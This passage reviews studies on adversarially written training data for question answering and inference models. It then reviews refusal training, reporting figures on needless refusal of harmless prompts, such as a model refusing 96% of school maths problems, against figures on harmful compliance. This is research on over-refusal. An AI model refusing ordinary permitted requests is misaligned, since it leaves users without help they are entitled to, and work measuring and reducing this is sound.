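On the twelve other collections, models trained on questions that had fooled a model scored 6 to 10 points lower than models trained on ordinary questions. On the adversarial tests, training on the successful questions helped only RoBERTa. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding, which fits the adversarial tests, where training on randomly chosen attempts worked at least as well as training on successes. But most of the drop on the other collections came from keeping only the successes. For BERT, switching from ordinary questions to random attempts lowered the score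 by about 3 points, and keeping only the successes lowered it by another 7.

Errors in the marked answers may account for part of this. The team had people check only about a fifth of the questions. A question whose marked answer is wrong will "fool" even a perfect model, so such questions are overrepresented among those that fooled the model, much as mislabelled photographs are among the images with the highest loss.

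Mixing in existing data didn't always solve the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the twelve collections after training on 23,100 existing questions alone. Adding the ordinary questions raised its average to 47.7%, while adding the successful ones lowered it to 42.2%. BERT started at 20.2% and improved with either addition, but more with the ordinary questions.

Writers trying to fool the model asked different kinds of questions. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 randomly chosen attempts to fool the model and 50 successful attempts. Questions beginning with "who" also became rarer, while those beginning with "what" rose from 416 in the ordinary set to 492 among the random attempts and 587 among the successful ones. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that BERT was good at dates and people, so writers learned not to ask about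 them, and suggest giving writers existing questions to edit, which would keep the mix closer to normal.

This is evidence of a skew, but only weak evidence of less variety, because a question beginning with "what" can be about nearly anything. The writers also asked more questions that required reasoning about numbers, which were otherwise rare. In samples of 100, 18 of the random attempts were of this kind, compared with 7 of the ordinary questions.

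### Twenty rounds of writing

A model trained on its own failures should stop making the same mistakes, so writers would then have to find new ways to fool it. To test this, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of data collection in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. They used only ten passages so that a model could improve quickly between rounds.

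One group of writers worked without a model. Another tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a copy that was trained on the group's statements after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. At least three other people labelled each statement, and the team kept it only if all three agreed or, after a disagreement, four out of five did. This left about 7,000 statements per group, or roughly 700 per passage.

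Experts then wrote about 1,000 test statements on the same passages without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, RoBERTa did best when trained on ordinary statements. By round 20 it did best when trained on statements aimed at the updated model, making 26% fewer errors than with ordinary ones. Its accuracy was then 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Statements aimed at the unchanging model also beat ordinary ones by the end, but by a smaller margin.

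Some of the benefit was specific to RoBERTa. When Wallace and colleagues trained another network, ALBERT, on the same data, it scored 85.8% with the updated-model statements and 83.1% with ordinary ones. That gap was about half the one seen with RoBERTa. Each adversarial statement also cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary one.

The team measured variety on equal numbers of statements from each group:

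| Measure | No model | Unchanging model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

Length alone could explain the 7 or 8% increase in the number of different words. Statements aimed at the updated model were a fifth longer, so that set contained about 84,000 words, compared with 70,000 in the ordinary set. A longer text nearly always contains more different words.

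The similarity score is better evidence. It measures how many short runs of words a statement shares with its closest match, so a lower score means less repetition, although longer statements also have more words that can differ. Statements aimed at the updated model were the least alike, while those aimed at the unchanging model were slightly more alike than ordinary ones. This pattern is consistent with writers reusing a trick until it stops working, but the differences are small.

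Variety may not be the main reason the data worked better. The wording of ordinary statements often reveals their label. A network given only the statements, without the passages, predicted the label correctly for 75.4% of ordinary statements and 69.7% of those aimed at the updated model. With fewer such clues, RoBERTa was less able to predict labels without using the passage.

### Why the two studies differ

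The test sets explain much of the disagreement. Wallace and colleagues' main test used the same ten passages as the training data. On two outside collections, models trained on any of the three kinds of data were about as accurate as the starting model. So neither study found that training on adversarial writing generally improves performance on text from other sources.

The number of rounds probably matters too. Kaushik and colleagues collected questions once, against models that didn't change. Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary text did better in early rounds and text written to fool the model did better later. But later rounds also brought more data, so the amount of text, rather than the number of model updates, could explain the reversal.

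The number of questions or statements per passage differed even more. The question-answering sets were larger overall but had only about three questions per passage, compared with roughly 700 statements in the other study. Three ordinary questions about a passage are unlikely to repeat one another, but after hundreds of statements, writers may be running out of obvious things to say. A model that rejects obvious statements could then help them find less obvious ones.

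The models also differed in strength. Before learning from any of the new questions, BERT gave exactly the right answer to only 32.5% of the ordinary ones, so writers needed little ingenuity to fool it. Wallace and colleagues' RoBERTa had already learned from three large collections, and writers fooled the updated version less often as the rounds went on. Writers have little reason to look for anything new when the model is weak and never changes. Neither study varied the model's strength while holding the task, the passages and the checking fixed, so it is unclear how much the difference in strength contributed.

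### Borderline prompts in refusal training

A similar question comes up when developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A model can fail by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Its decision boundary separates the requests it answers from those it refuses, and a borderline prompt might be a harmless request worded much like a harmful one.

No published experiment seems to compare equally large sets of borderline and varied prompts and report both kinds of error. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They trained models to refuse a set of harmful prompts and to answer one of two sets of harmless ones. The general set had about 22,000 everyday instructions, while the borderline set had only 248 prompts, made by rewriting harmful training prompts to remove only the harm. For example, a request to break into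 a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally.

The table gives average percentages over five harmless and three harmful test sets, calculated from the reported results.

| Model and training | Needless refusal, general set | Needless refusal, borderline set | Harmful compliance, general set | Harmful compliance, borderline set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | 89.6 | 28.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
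| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | 67.5 | 28.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning to refuse even after starting to agree | 57.3 | 22.2 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 16.2 | 2.8 | 13.3 |

The 248 borderline prompts reduced needless refusal far more than the 22,000 general ones, but they increased harmful compliance every time. With reinforcement learning, harmful compliance rose by more than ten points, which many developers would not accept.

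The general set may have been a weak baseline. Llama 3 had trained on thousands of instructions paired with answers and still refused 96% of school maths problems, which suggests that the harmful prompts had too much weight in the mix. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry", which can miscount them.

In a more direct test of closeness, the rewrites were loosened so that the prompts kept less of the harmful originals. On one harmless test set, needless refusal rose from 21.1% with the close rewrites to 54.6% and then 60.3% with looser ones. On one harmful test set, compliance fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%. So closeness seems to matter, but the looser rewrites also dropped details, which probably made the prompts more alike.

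López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a narrower policy in *Safety for Whom?*. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. Training on refusals alone raised refusal of the manipulative requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised refusal on a test of safe prompts that look dangerous from 2% to 74%.

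A separate comparison added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful prompts. On new pairs of prompts, needless refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. This is a good tradeoff for most purposes. But the counterparts were added rather than substituted for an equal number of varied prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that the harmless prompts needed to closely resemble the harmful ones.

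López-Ávila and colleagues also made a borderline and fairly varied set of 11,955 harmless prompts that look dangerous, covering 18 types. It led to fewer needless refusals and fewer unsafe responses than a set of 5,000 general prompts. However, the sets differed in size, and the answers to the general prompts came from an outside source. The source of the answers could explain much of the difference, because in another test, replacing outside answers with the model's own cut the needless refusal rate from 15.2% to 5.2%.

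Choosing both sets from the same pool avoids some of these problems. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models on harmless prompts that looked risky, chosen either for closeness to the safety boundary or at random. On an existing benchmark, LLaMA2's needless refusal rate was 76.5% before this training, 75.1% after training on random prompts and 73.8% after training on boundary prompts. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 52.3%, 50.8% and 49.5%. Boundary prompts beat random ones by only 1.3 points for each model, and Pan and colleagues didn't report harmful compliance for this comparison, so the models could have refused less simply because they became more permissive.

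Other developers start by collecting prompts that cover many kinds of harm. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gathered about 41,000 harmful prompts from 18 sources in eight categories of harm, and kept the 2,368 whose model-written answers got top marks from an automatic grader. They then repeatedly removed a prompt from the most overrepresented combination of source and category until 1,000 remained. Training on these raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses from 45.4% to 93.3% and lowered its score on reasoning tests by three points. But the researchers attribute the success mainly to the strict grading and to answers that reason through a written safety policy, so the result is little evidence of how much the balancing helped.
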